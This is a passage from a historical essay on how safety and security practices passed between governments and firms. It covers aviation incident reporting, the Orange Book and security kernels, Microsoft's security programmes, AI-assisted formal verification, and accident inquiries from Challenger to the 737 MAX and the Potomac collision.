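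The FAA set up its own reporting program in May 1975, but according to Connell it received no reports in six months. Eisenbraun explains in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* that the FAA can punish people who break its rules, so a pilot who reported a mistake might be supplying evidence against himself. The pilots' union said the FAA could not receive the reports and proposed NASA instead. NASA studied human error and wanted the data, and it had no power over anyone's licence. It had already started designing a voluntary scheme based on a military one known as "any mouse", a pun on "anonymous". The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding.

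Many airlines also collect reports themselves. But NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that a company may suppress information that makes it look bad, and that fear of lawsuits can distort its inquiries. If the company doesn't share its reports, other airlines also learn nothing from them, as happened before the TWA crash.

Reports are confidential. If the FAA learns of a violation by other means, it can still record it, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if a report reached NASA within ten days. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, this protection covers only inadvertent violations that did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the person must have had no other violation in the previous five years. Two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter with questions. Staff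 then remove everything that could identify the reporter and destroy the original.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 106,000 in all of 2023. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) states that the system now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026, and mechanics sent 260.

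These counts are a poor measure of how safe flying is. Reports fell to about 66,000 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, and their later rise does not mean that flying became more dangerous. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample. Counts from a company-based program are similarly ambiguous. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from the ACSF, a charter-flight safety group, shows monthly reports from its members falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. The group suggests seasonal effects and better safety as explanations, but acknowledges that participation may also have dropped.

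NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) demonstrably passes on warnings that people act on. In the system's first quarter, its staff sent out 130 alerts and received responses to 108, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Pilots later reported that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them. NASA's staff issued an alert, the plant eventually repositioned the mirrors, and complaints declined. But ASRS cannot order anyone to fix anything, and NASA accepts that no one can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

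### Routine analysis of flight data

Crash recorders gave airlines information that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. By the early 1970s British airlines, then state-owned, were copying data from ordinary flights and checking it for safety problems. Software compares each flight with set limits, such as a maximum speed at 500 feet on the approach, and flags any flight that goes outside them. Fifty fast approaches to the same runway suggest a problem with the procedure or with the instructions from air traffic control, while a single one may be just one pilot's error. Usually an analyst whom the pilots trust, often a union member, can ask a crew what happened without giving their names to managers.

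American airlines were slower to adopt these programs, partly because they and their pilots feared that the FAA or lawyers would use the data against them. The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Safe Flight into the Next Millennium* (1998) reports that a commission created by Congress stressed the programs' value in the late 1990s. In 2001 the FAA limited its own use of the data for punishment. Aviation Week's *And the Grandparent of Safety Reporting Systems* credits ASRS as the origin of the American programs. ASRS may be the origin of the promise not to punish, but the technique itself is older.

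The US armed forces copied safety practices from the airlines in the 2000s. The Air Force began with large transport aircraft, which fly much as airliners do. Fighters need different limits, because their normal manoeuvres would set off most of the warnings airlines use.

Airlines supply most of the evidence of benefit, usually by counting risky approaches before and after they change a procedure. They have an interest in good results, but the flight recorder covers every flight, so a lower count can't simply be the result of pilots having stopped reporting.

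### Public inquiries and privileged ones

Since 1934 American law has required the government to publish its findings on the probable cause of fatal civil air crashes, and has barred their use as evidence in court. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has done this work since 1967, and in 1975 it became independent of the Department of Transportation, which contains the FAA, so that it could criticise the regulator freely. It can recommend changes but not order them. The FAA took 25 years to act on two public NTSB recommendations from 1999 on rudders and jammed flight controls, which it addressed as part of its 2024 rule on hidden failures.

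The armed forces often hold two separate investigations after a serious crash. A safety board works quickly to find the cause. The services treat its confidential witness statements and deliberations as privileged, which means they will not release them or use them to discipline anyone. A legal investigation collects its own evidence for the public, the families and any disciplinary case.

The services give several reasons for the privilege. Other crews may be flying the same type of aircraft, perhaps in combat, and need to know quickly if it has a fault. Military witnesses can face a court-martial, so they may hide a mistake unless they are promised confidentiality. Manufacturers may also be franker about their own equipment if injured pilots can't use what they say to sue them. In 1984 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold confidential witness statements in a dispute with the maker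 of an ejection seat.

The argument about candour is plausible, and ASRS depends on the same reasoning. But outsiders can't check whether a privileged board reached the right conclusion, or whether commanders acted on it. Sagan found a similar problem with secrecy in the nuclear arsenal. Civil aviation handles the problem by protecting people who report incidents in confidence, while excluding accidents from that protection and investigating them publicly. Military accidents also lead to a public inquiry when they involve a civil aircraft, as in the January 2025 collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner over the Potomac River.

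### Which way the practices moved

Hazard analysis best fits the idea that the state invents safety practices and firms inherit them, although a telephone company's laboratory devised the fault tree. Flight-data analysis fits it worst, because American forces learned the practice from airlines that were by then mostly private, though state-owned airlines in Britain were among the pioneers. Crew resource management (CRM) and incident reporting both grew out of joint work, and the pilots' union, which was neither state nor firm, had a decisive say in where the incident reports went.

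The airlines also never took sole charge of these practices. The FAA still approves the hazard analysis, and NASA still receives the reports. This history shows that safety practices can pass to private firms under strong oversight. There is much less reason to expect the same in an open market without a safety regulator, where the theory of incomplete contracts predicts that firms will cut any spending that nobody requires of them.

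Most of this history also consists of dates when someone issued a standard, opened an office or started a course, which can't show whether people follow the practices. By the late 1990s the FAA required airlines to teach CRM, but researchers who had helped develop it worried that many people taking the course had forgotten its purpose.

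## Computer security practices traced from military to commercial systems

Airlines adopted their safety practices under continued regulation, but computer makers had no comparable regulator when the US military tried to pass on its methods for protecting secrets, and most of those methods did not last. Computer security differs from aircraft safety because an attacker may be deliberately looking for weaknesses. But engineers in both fields have to show that a system will not do harm even in conditions they did not think to test.

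### Users with different clearances on one machine

Early computers ran one job at a time, so a military office could lock the machine in a vault. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, gives the example of the Military Airlift Command, whose flights were mostly unclassified. A few missions were secret, and by 1970 the command wanted to handle them on the same mainframe that people without clearance used.

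The Pentagon asked a task force under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation to study the security of shared computers. Its 1970 report concluded that existing technology could not protect secrets on them. According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), Air Force major Roger Schell thought the task force had listed problems and offered almost no solutions. He commissioned a second panel under the consultant James Anderson, which reported in 1972. Teams that tried to break into existing systems had always succeeded, even after expensive repairs. The panel estimated that the lack of a secure shared computer cost the Air Force $100 million a year, and it proposed $8 million of research.

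Schell did not think testing could show that a system was secure, since a failed break-in might only mean that the testers lacked imagination. He wanted a design that people could prove correct.

### How a security kernel works

The panel adopted Schell's idea of a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to access data. Programs must not be able to bypass or alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse completely. A security kernel is the core software that does this job, underneath the rest of the operating system.

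Suppose a program working for an officer with a Secret clearance tries to open a file.

1. The hardware blocks direct access, so the program has to ask the kernel.
2. The kernel looks up the program's clearance and the file's classification.
3. It applies two rules, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation set out mathematically in the 1970s. A program may not read anything above its own level, and it may not write to a file below the level of what it is reading.
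4. If the file is Top Secret, the kernel refuses to let the program read it. If the file is Confidential, the program may read it but may not copy Secret material into it.

The second rule guards against a Trojan horse, a useful program with hidden instructions to copy whatever the officer opens into an unclassified file. The kernel blocks the copy, so nobody has to inspect every program for hidden instructions. Likewise, if the kernel is correct, mistakes in the rest of the operating system can't give secrets to the wrong user.

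Real systems needed exceptions. A program that sends documents at every classification level to the printers has to break the second rule, so engineers must show separately that it is trustworthy. Information can also leak through features not designed to carry it. For example, many systems stop users from changing a file while someone else is reading it. A Top Secret program could open and close an unclassified file in a pattern, and a program without clearance could detect the pattern by tracking when its own attempts to write to the file failed. Engineers could slow these "covert channels" but found it infeasible to remove them all.

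### A trap door in the Pentagon's own computer

Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT that Honeywell sold commercially, had security as a goal from the start. Schell and a lieutenant, Paul Karger, attacked it and published the results in 1974. They broke into the development machine at MIT and planted a trap door, a hidden way past the controls. Honeywell then distributed the trap door to the Pentagon's Multics computer. Their report included a hint about it, but nobody found it until about a year later, during a security audit at General Motors. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) recounts the episode.

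Honeywell at first turned down a proposal for security work because it considered Multics secure enough. After the attack, it added classification labels and the rules that go with them, and shipped them to every customer. The next step was to rebuild Multics around a kernel, but the Air Force stopped the work in 1976. According to Lipner, some senior Air Force executives believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving.

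### The Orange Book

By the late 1970s, Stephen Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, wanted computer companies to build security into their ordinary products and a government centre to evaluate them. The centre opened in 1981 inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. In 1983 it published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. The book sorted systems into security classes, each adding requirements to those of the class below.

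| Class | Main additions | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Users can decide who may open their files | 1 |
| C2 | Records of what each user did, and no leftover data in new files | 32 |
| B1 | Classification labels, with rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | A clearly defined formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design follows the model | 5 |
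| A1 | Formal proof, with approved software tools, that the design follows the model | 4 |

(The totals add up Lipner's yearly figures. Some products appear more than once.)

Even A1 required proof only of the design. Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built one of the leading theorem-proving programs, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof", because the programmers might write code that differed from the design the mathematicians had checked. Peter Neumann, who had worked on Multics, replied that proving the code was pointless if the design was wrong, and that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, the vendor would have released several newer versions.

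The centre expected companies to start at C2, use B1 as "training wheels", and then build the stronger systems the military needed. Most companies stopped at C2 or B1.

### Few buyers and slow evaluations

Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When the company considered a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent compared with B3, so Honeywell gave up further formal work. Another A1 system, the network security device Blacker, spent five years in evaluation.

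Evaluations at the lower classes also caused trouble. A draft of the Orange Book had named IBM's RACF as an example of C2, but in 1984 the evaluators gave it only C1. They also began to demand detailed design documents for C2 and B1, though the Orange Book barely required them. Companies hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers.

Digital Equipment Corporation went furthest among the large manufacturers. In 1981 it conceived a security kernel for its popular VAX computers, and it later kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory, cut off from the company's network. Customers were testing the kernel by late 1989, and the developers were confident it could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled the project in 1990. Steven Lipner, who later wrote the history of the Orange Book, was the manager who made that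 decision, so he has some stake in the view that the market was too small.

### Why the strong systems did not sell

High-assurance work was expensive, but perhaps less so than its reputation suggests. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Richard Smith, 2001) draws on unusually good records from LOCK, a government-funded project that aimed for an A1 rating. Formal specification and proof took 37,581 hours, adding 58 percent to the 64,448 hours of ordinary programming for the security-critical software. All the high-assurance tasks together added 26 percent to the cost of the project's software, which a buyer with valuable secrets might well pay. Delay was probably a bigger problem than cost, because competing products improved while the proofs and evaluations went on.

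Export rules were another obstacle, and MacKenzie and Pottinger quote Digital's staff as saying that controls on B3 and A1 systems would have interfered with sales even to close NATO allies. But American agencies, which needed no export licence, also bought very few of these systems. They would put strong security requirements in a request for bids and then waive or weaken them.

Digital had built a secure time-sharing system, but its intended customers were meanwhile moving to workstations, and its first version did not support Ethernet, the standard office network. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a retrospective by Orange Book contributor Schaefer, notes that the book's classes explicitly addressed standalone computers. In a Navy experiment with military email, a system that followed the Bell–LaPadula rules proved almost unusable.

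Commercial buyers also had different security needs from the military. Banks cared more about someone altering an account than about someone reading it, and they had no hierarchy of clearances to enforce. Lipner puts most weight on this mismatch and on the small size of the government market. The mismatch explains the pattern in the table better than export rules do, because features that companies could use, such as C2's audit records, are now common, while labels are not.

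Karger and Schell dispute that customers ever made a choice, because the big vendors never offered them a secure mainstream product. Schell's company sold a security kernel, so he had an interest too. But the mismatch cannot explain why later systems lacked Multics's protection against buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a space than it can hold and an attacker uses the excess to take control. Multics had almost none, since its programming language tracked the maximum length of text and its hardware could prevent data from being run as instructions. Thirty years later, buffer overflows were among the most common ways into a computer, though a bank would have wanted protection from them as much as an air force. Buyers could not easily see that protection when comparing two products, and vendors rarely paid for break-ins, so its loss looks more like the hidden cost-cutting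 that contract theory predicts.

The government eventually created a market for systems in the lower Orange Book classes. A 1987 policy, known as "C2 by '92", directed agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and many more products completed evaluations. In the late 1990s, however, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products proved no harder to attack than others. Evaluation then survived for some years mainly as paperwork. In 2014 the American successor to the Orange Book scheme stopped broad evaluations of operating systems because they did not justify their cost.

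### Airborne software, where the rules lasted

Civil aviation also asked for expensive evidence about software, and manufacturers still produce it. Since the early 1980s the main standard has been DO-178, which committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators write through RTCA, a private non-profit body. The FAA accepts it as a way to meet the certification rules. The amount of work required depends on how much harm a fault could do, rated on the same scale from minor to catastrophic that engineers use for the rest of the aircraft.

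For software whose failure could be catastrophic, engineers must trace every requirement to the code and test each decision thoroughly. Imagine a program that allows reverse thrust if the lever is back and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground. The three conditions can combine in eight ways. The standard asks for tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes four:

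| Lever back | Left wheels down | Right wheels down | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |

The first two rows differ only in the lever, the first and third only in the left wheels, and the last two only in the right wheels. With ten conditions, the number of tests can fall from 1,024 to 11.

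The main difference from the Orange Book is probably that nobody can sell an airliner without certification. Every manufacturer bears the cost, so none can undercut the others by skipping it. Aircraft software also changes slowly enough for the certification evidence to stay valid, and passengers, airlines and manufacturers all want to avoid a crash. It is harder to say how much each part of the standard contributes. Few accidents have come from airborne code that failed to meet its specification, but the standard protects less against a bad specification, as the 737 MAX showed.

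Security and flight safety later began to overlap. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that some versions of the Boeing 777 physically connected the seat entertainment units to the flight-critical computers. Boeing's developers had to make sure that passengers could not interfere with the controls, and they borrowed the military's method of hiring teams to try to break in.

### Microsoft's revival of security work

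State direction had not made the early internet secure. The ARPANET served a small community of researchers, and most of its traffic travelled unencrypted between machines configured to trust each other. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, disrupted thousands of computers. The Pentagon had earlier tried to build a more secure network, Autodin II, around a kernel and formal proof. The project involved a court fight over the meaning of "formal specification", and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1982, when it was two and a half years late.

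In the 1990s companies connected millions of personal computers to the internet, most of them running Microsoft's software. After two damaging worms in 2001, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff in January 2002 to put security ahead of new features. The company halted most work on Windows for about two months while thousands of engineers took training and searched old code for flaws. From 2004 it required most products to follow a routine called the Security Development Lifecycle.

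Lipner created that routine and led the team behind it for years. He had worked on military computer security at MITRE in the 1970s, before managing and cancelling Digital's kernel. At Microsoft he left out the classification labels and the proofs. Product teams instead had to list how an attacker might harm each product, run tools that look for dangerous code, and pass a final review by security staff outside the team. These steps closely resemble written hazard analysis, readiness review and independent judgement. In 2004 Microsoft also turned on a Windows feature that stops processors from running data as instructions, much as Multics had done.

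Microsoft reported fewer than half as many serious security bulletins for the first Windows server system after its 2002 security push as for its predecessor over a similar period. Bulletin counts depend on how hard people look for flaws, but outside researchers were looking harder by then, which makes the drop more impressive. No regulator had ordered the change. The pressure came from large customers, who could finally see the damage and had threatened to leave.

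The improvement did not hold everywhere. In May and June 2023, intruders linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge proof of identity. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using activity logs it paid extra for.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up in 2022, investigated the intrusion. In April 2024 it concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused an outage, and had no automated process to take over. It still did not know how the intruders got the key, and for months it left an explanation online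 that it knew to be unsupported. The Board also found that other large cloud companies had controls Microsoft lacked, which makes its finding stronger than one based on a single failure. It judged that Microsoft had drifted away from Gates's 2002 instruction, which is close to what Rasmussen's theory would predict once a safety campaign loses force.

At a congressional hearing that June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. The company expanded the Secure Future Initiative, a program it had begun in November 2023, and tied part of senior executives' pay to security. It said it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work and moved its signing keys into better-protected systems that replace them automatically. In April 2025 it reported that it had nearly completed five of the program's 28 objectives and made significant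 progress on 11 more.

All these figures come from Microsoft. In July 2025, attackers got around an incomplete fix to its SharePoint software and broke into hundreds of organisations, including the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons. The Board could not check on the company's progress because the government had dismissed its members that January. Unlike the NTSB, the Board had never had its own permanent investigators or the power to compel evidence.

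### The falling cost of proof

Formal proof continued mostly in research groups. Heiser and Elphinstone, two of the Australian researchers who developed the small seL4 kernel, describe it as the first operating system kernel with a complete formal verification of its implementation. The proof, finished in 2009, covered the code itself, which the Orange Book had never required. It took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Few companies could fund that much work on software they planned to change soon.

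AI has now sharply reduced the labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). Nobody has to read them all, because a small, verified checking program rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*.

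The new proofs cover much less than seL4's did. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that 239 test programs built from the libraries will not crash or misuse memory, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a simplified model of a computer. A library could pass and still give the wrong answer. People also have to decide which properties matter, and the LOCK records suggest that this can leave out many flaws. Formal work found 68 percent of the flaws detected in LOCK's critical security mechanisms. But Smith found that when the team turned LOCK into a working military mail system, only 14 percent of the flaws were of a kind that formal methods could detect.

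## Accident inquiries into state programs, contractors and aircraft makers

Accident investigators can often find out whether people followed a safety practice on a given day by questioning witnesses, replaying recordings and reading internal messages. Their inquiries into two space shuttle disasters, the loss of a British military aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and a collision over the Potomac River in Washington cover several ways of dividing safety work between governments and firms.

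### Challenger, with NASA in charge

NASA owned the shuttle and decided when to launch it. A contractor, Morton-Thiokol, made the solid rocket boosters, whose segments met at joints sealed by rubber O-rings. On the cold morning of 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in Challenger's right booster. The gas burned into the external fuel tank, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

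A presidential commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, investigated the Challenger accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reviews its findings. NASA and Morton-Thiokol had repeatedly seen the booster joints malfunction but had not tested them adequately or solved the problem. Before the launch, NASA had required Morton-Thiokol to prove that flying was unsafe, when it should have asked for proof that flying was safe. The commission called NASA's safety program "silent". For example, Kennedy notes that Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, did not send its monthly problem reports to the managers one level up.

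The commission reported in June 1986, a few months before the Chernobyl reviewers coined the phrase "safety culture". It described the problem as management, communication and a launch schedule that NASA lacked the resources to meet. It called for a redesigned joint, tested across the full range of operating conditions, including temperature, and for a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA.

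NASA redesigned the joint and set up the office, but never gave the office that authority. Each human spaceflight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. NASA also moved shuttle management from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters, where Apollo had been managed, but moved it back in 1996. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle program at headquarters, argued several times that moving it back would restore the flawed structure of 1986. NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, listened to him but went ahead, and O'Connor resigned.

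### Columbia and the 1996 contract

During Columbia's launch in January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the external tank and damaged the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing when the shuttle returned on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, so managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was still in orbit, William Readdy, a senior NASA official, did not take up a Defense Department offer of satellite images of the damage, according to Space.com's *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. In 2001 Readdy had testified that NASA had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five.

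By then a private company was doing much of the work. In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space program, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system". The committee advised NASA to hand operations to one company and to reduce both its oversight and its safety staff. NASA's own safety advisory panel replied that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton to defend the existing practice of having a government team and a contractor team check each other's work before every launch.

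NASA signed the contract in October 1996 with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. Boeing soon took over Rockwell's half. The company prepared the shuttles, trained the astronauts and took over many inspections that NASA employees had done. NASA still owned the shuttles, managed the overall safety process and decided whether to launch, but it now learned about much of the work through audits and "technical insight". The company had to pass safety "gates" before it could earn performance fees, but the gates could cover only what NASA could define and measure. The company kept 35 percent of any savings and NASA kept the rest. In Hart and colleagues' model, the private owner keeps all the savings, so United Space Alliance should have been less tempted to cut corners.

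The Columbia board listed the outsourcing of safety oversight, budget cuts and schedule pressure among the roots of the accident. It also judged that Kraft's description of the shuttle did not match reality. According to Warwick's report for Flight International, the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, said the organisational cause was "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and ...". A union of NASA engineers went further, arguing in SpaceNews that outsourcing had made mission assurance "a true problem", though its members' jobs were at stake.

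The contract was probably not the main cause. Marshall had resisted giving up its contracts, so the contract never covered the external tank that shed the foam. NASA had also started cutting its shuttle staff years before the contract. The number of civil servants on the program fell from 3,781 in 1993 to 1,718 in 2002, and more than half of that drop came by 1996. Contractor staff fell more slowly, so the number each NASA employee had to oversee rose from about seven to about nine over the same period. These cuts would have weakened NASA's checks under almost any contract. NASA's own managers also showed little interest in the foam strike during the flight.

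Moving work between sites did some harm, however. Boeing engineers used a computer model to estimate how badly the foam had damaged the wing. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Houston, and the engineer who ran the model had little experience with it.

The board made 29 recommendations, 15 of them for NASA to carry out before the next flight. Besides the independent technical authority, it asked for a headquarters safety office with direct authority over the program's safety staff. The Rogers commission had asked for much the same office 17 years earlier. NASA did create a technical authority this time. But SpaceRef published an assessment of NASA's return-to-flight work that described the organisational and behavioural problems in human spaceflight as "still pervasive".

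### The Nimrod's safety case

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force also used for surveillance over land. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked into a bay that contained a very hot air duct.

Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, investigated for the government and published the Nimrod Review in October 2009. He traced the fire to three design decisions over about twenty years. Hawker Siddeley, a private firm, installed the hot duct in the original aircraft. Its successor, British Aerospace, extended the system in about 1979, while the company was state-owned, and added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight in about 1989, after its privatisation. The manufacturers therefore made dangerous design choices under both state and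 private ownership.

The Nimrod's safety case gave the RAF a chance to catch the danger. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. A rule of September 2002 required one for every military aircraft. Three organisations shared the work on the Nimrod's, which had already begun in 2001.

| Organisation | Its part in the safety case | What the Review found |
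|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, successor to British Aerospace | Identify and assess the hazards | It left about 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, and gave its customer the impression that the work was complete |
| Nimrod project team at the Ministry of Defence | Settle the remaining hazards and accept the case | It accepted BAE's work with little challenge and rated the fire risk from the hot duct as tolerable |
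| QinetiQ, a company formed from the ministry's research laboratories in 2001 | Advise independently | It supported the sign-off without checking the work properly |

In November 2004, while the team was still working on the case, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. The Review considered this a missed "wake up call", according to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

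The Review called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Everyone involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, so from the start they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. Each organisation could also assume that another would catch its mistakes. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* stresses that the ministry had contracted out the work and failed to ask intelligent questions about the result.

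BAE objected that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That may be true of the exact leak, because the fire destroyed much of the evidence. But it does not excuse the safety case, which is meant to deal with hazards before anyone knows which one will cause an accident.

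Haddon-Cave also blamed changes in the ministry that were unrelated to BAE. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry reorganised repeatedly and told its logistics branch to cut costs by a fifth. One former senior officer told him that RAF engineers had needed to master airworthiness to get ahead in the 1990s, but by 2004 they needed to master their budgets instead. The chain of command that ran the aircraft within budget also judged whether they were fit to fly. Responsibility for airworthiness was spread so widely that it was hard to tell who held it.

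Britain created a military aviation regulator in response to the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009). Haddon-Cave said in a public statement that December that the Ministry of Defence had accepted 80 of the Review's 84 recommendations, and the Military Aviation Authority opened in April 2010. The authority sets the rules, audits units and manufacturers, and can withhold approval. It is independent of the people who buy and fly the aircraft, but it belongs to the ministry and so is not independent of the state. Named senior officers, called duty holders, became personally responsible for the risk to life in the flying under their command.

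The Review also wanted to shorten safety cases and rename them "risk cases". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists among the Review's principles that the cases should be "home-grown", meaning written by the people who understand and operate the system. A contractor can still supply the analysis, but the operator has to think it through.

### The 737 MAX and checks by the maker's own staff

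Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down in those conditions. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on that sensor alone, so it repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

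FAA rules prohibit designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted activation of MCAS within seconds, so it rated such an activation as less than catastrophic. That rating allowed the design to be approved with one sensor.

Boeing employees also performed many of the checks for the government. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets a manufacturer's staff approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on its behalf. Boeing has held this authority since 2009, and more than 1,000 people work in its unit. The FAA could hardly hire that many specialists, and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone, but Boeing pays the people who do these checks for the FAA.

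A regulator that does its own checks still depends on what the company tells it, so delegation does not explain everything that went wrong with the MAX. The FAA's own specialists decided how much training MAX pilots needed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had misled those specialists about MCAS, which the FAA then left out of its training report.

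In 2020 Congress ordered a panel of outside experts to review safety at manufacturers authorised to do checks for the FAA, which for large airliners meant Boeing. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of documents and conducted over 250 interviews. It published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024, in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company. Staff, including some who did checks for the FAA, doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the unit responsible for these checks to protect its staff, but managers could still influence their pay and the order of layoffs.

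Boeing had introduced a safety management system, a formal routine for finding and tracking hazards and checking that fixes work. The system's documents followed international standards, but many employees didn't understand their role in it. Boeing counted how many people completed the training but didn't measure whether they learned anything. The company had once led the industry in designing cockpits around what pilots can do, but the panel said this skill had eroded as Boeing reorganised, cut staff and moved its headquarters away from Seattle.

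Product safety made up about 4 percent of Boeing executives' annual bonuses for 2022. In August 2023 the company changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". The bonus weighting seems to be better evidence of Boeing's priorities than the policy's wording, though a low weight could also mean that the board treated safety as a basic duty rather than something to reward.

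ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that Boeing replied that it had taken "important steps" since 2020 and had more work to do. Before that reply, in January 2024, a panel had blown off a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. The NTSB later blamed Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers properly, and also criticised the FAA's oversight. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. It accepted all 53 recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), including nine that were wholly or partly for the FAA itself.

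In 2024 the FAA also required aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems, and it gave existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply. Boeing's system had been voluntary, and the Senate Commerce Committee had wanted one "with teeth".

Kelly Ortberg became Boeing's chief executive in August 2024, and in December 2025 the company bought back Spirit AeroSystems, its fuselage supplier. The FAA allowed Boeing to build up to 42 MAX aircraft a month from October 2025. It also let Boeing resume issuing some final airworthiness certificates. Boeing and FAA inspectors alternate weeks, which lets the FAA compare the two sets of inspections.

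Two weeks before it restored that authority, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague in the delegated unit to sign off a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the colleague had found that it did not meet standards. The expert panel had been interviewing staff about this kind of pressure during the same months.

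### The Potomac collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following a published route that passed close below the approach to runway 33. Its crew told the controller they could see the jet, but they had probably mistaken other lights for it. They were also flying above the route's maximum altitude, likely because the altimeter, within its permitted error, read about 100 feet too low.

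The Army flew the helicopter, and PSA, a subsidiary of American Airlines, flew the jet. The FAA designed the route, ran the control tower and regulated the airline. It was therefore both operator and regulator, although it had created a separate office in 2004 to oversee its air traffic branch.

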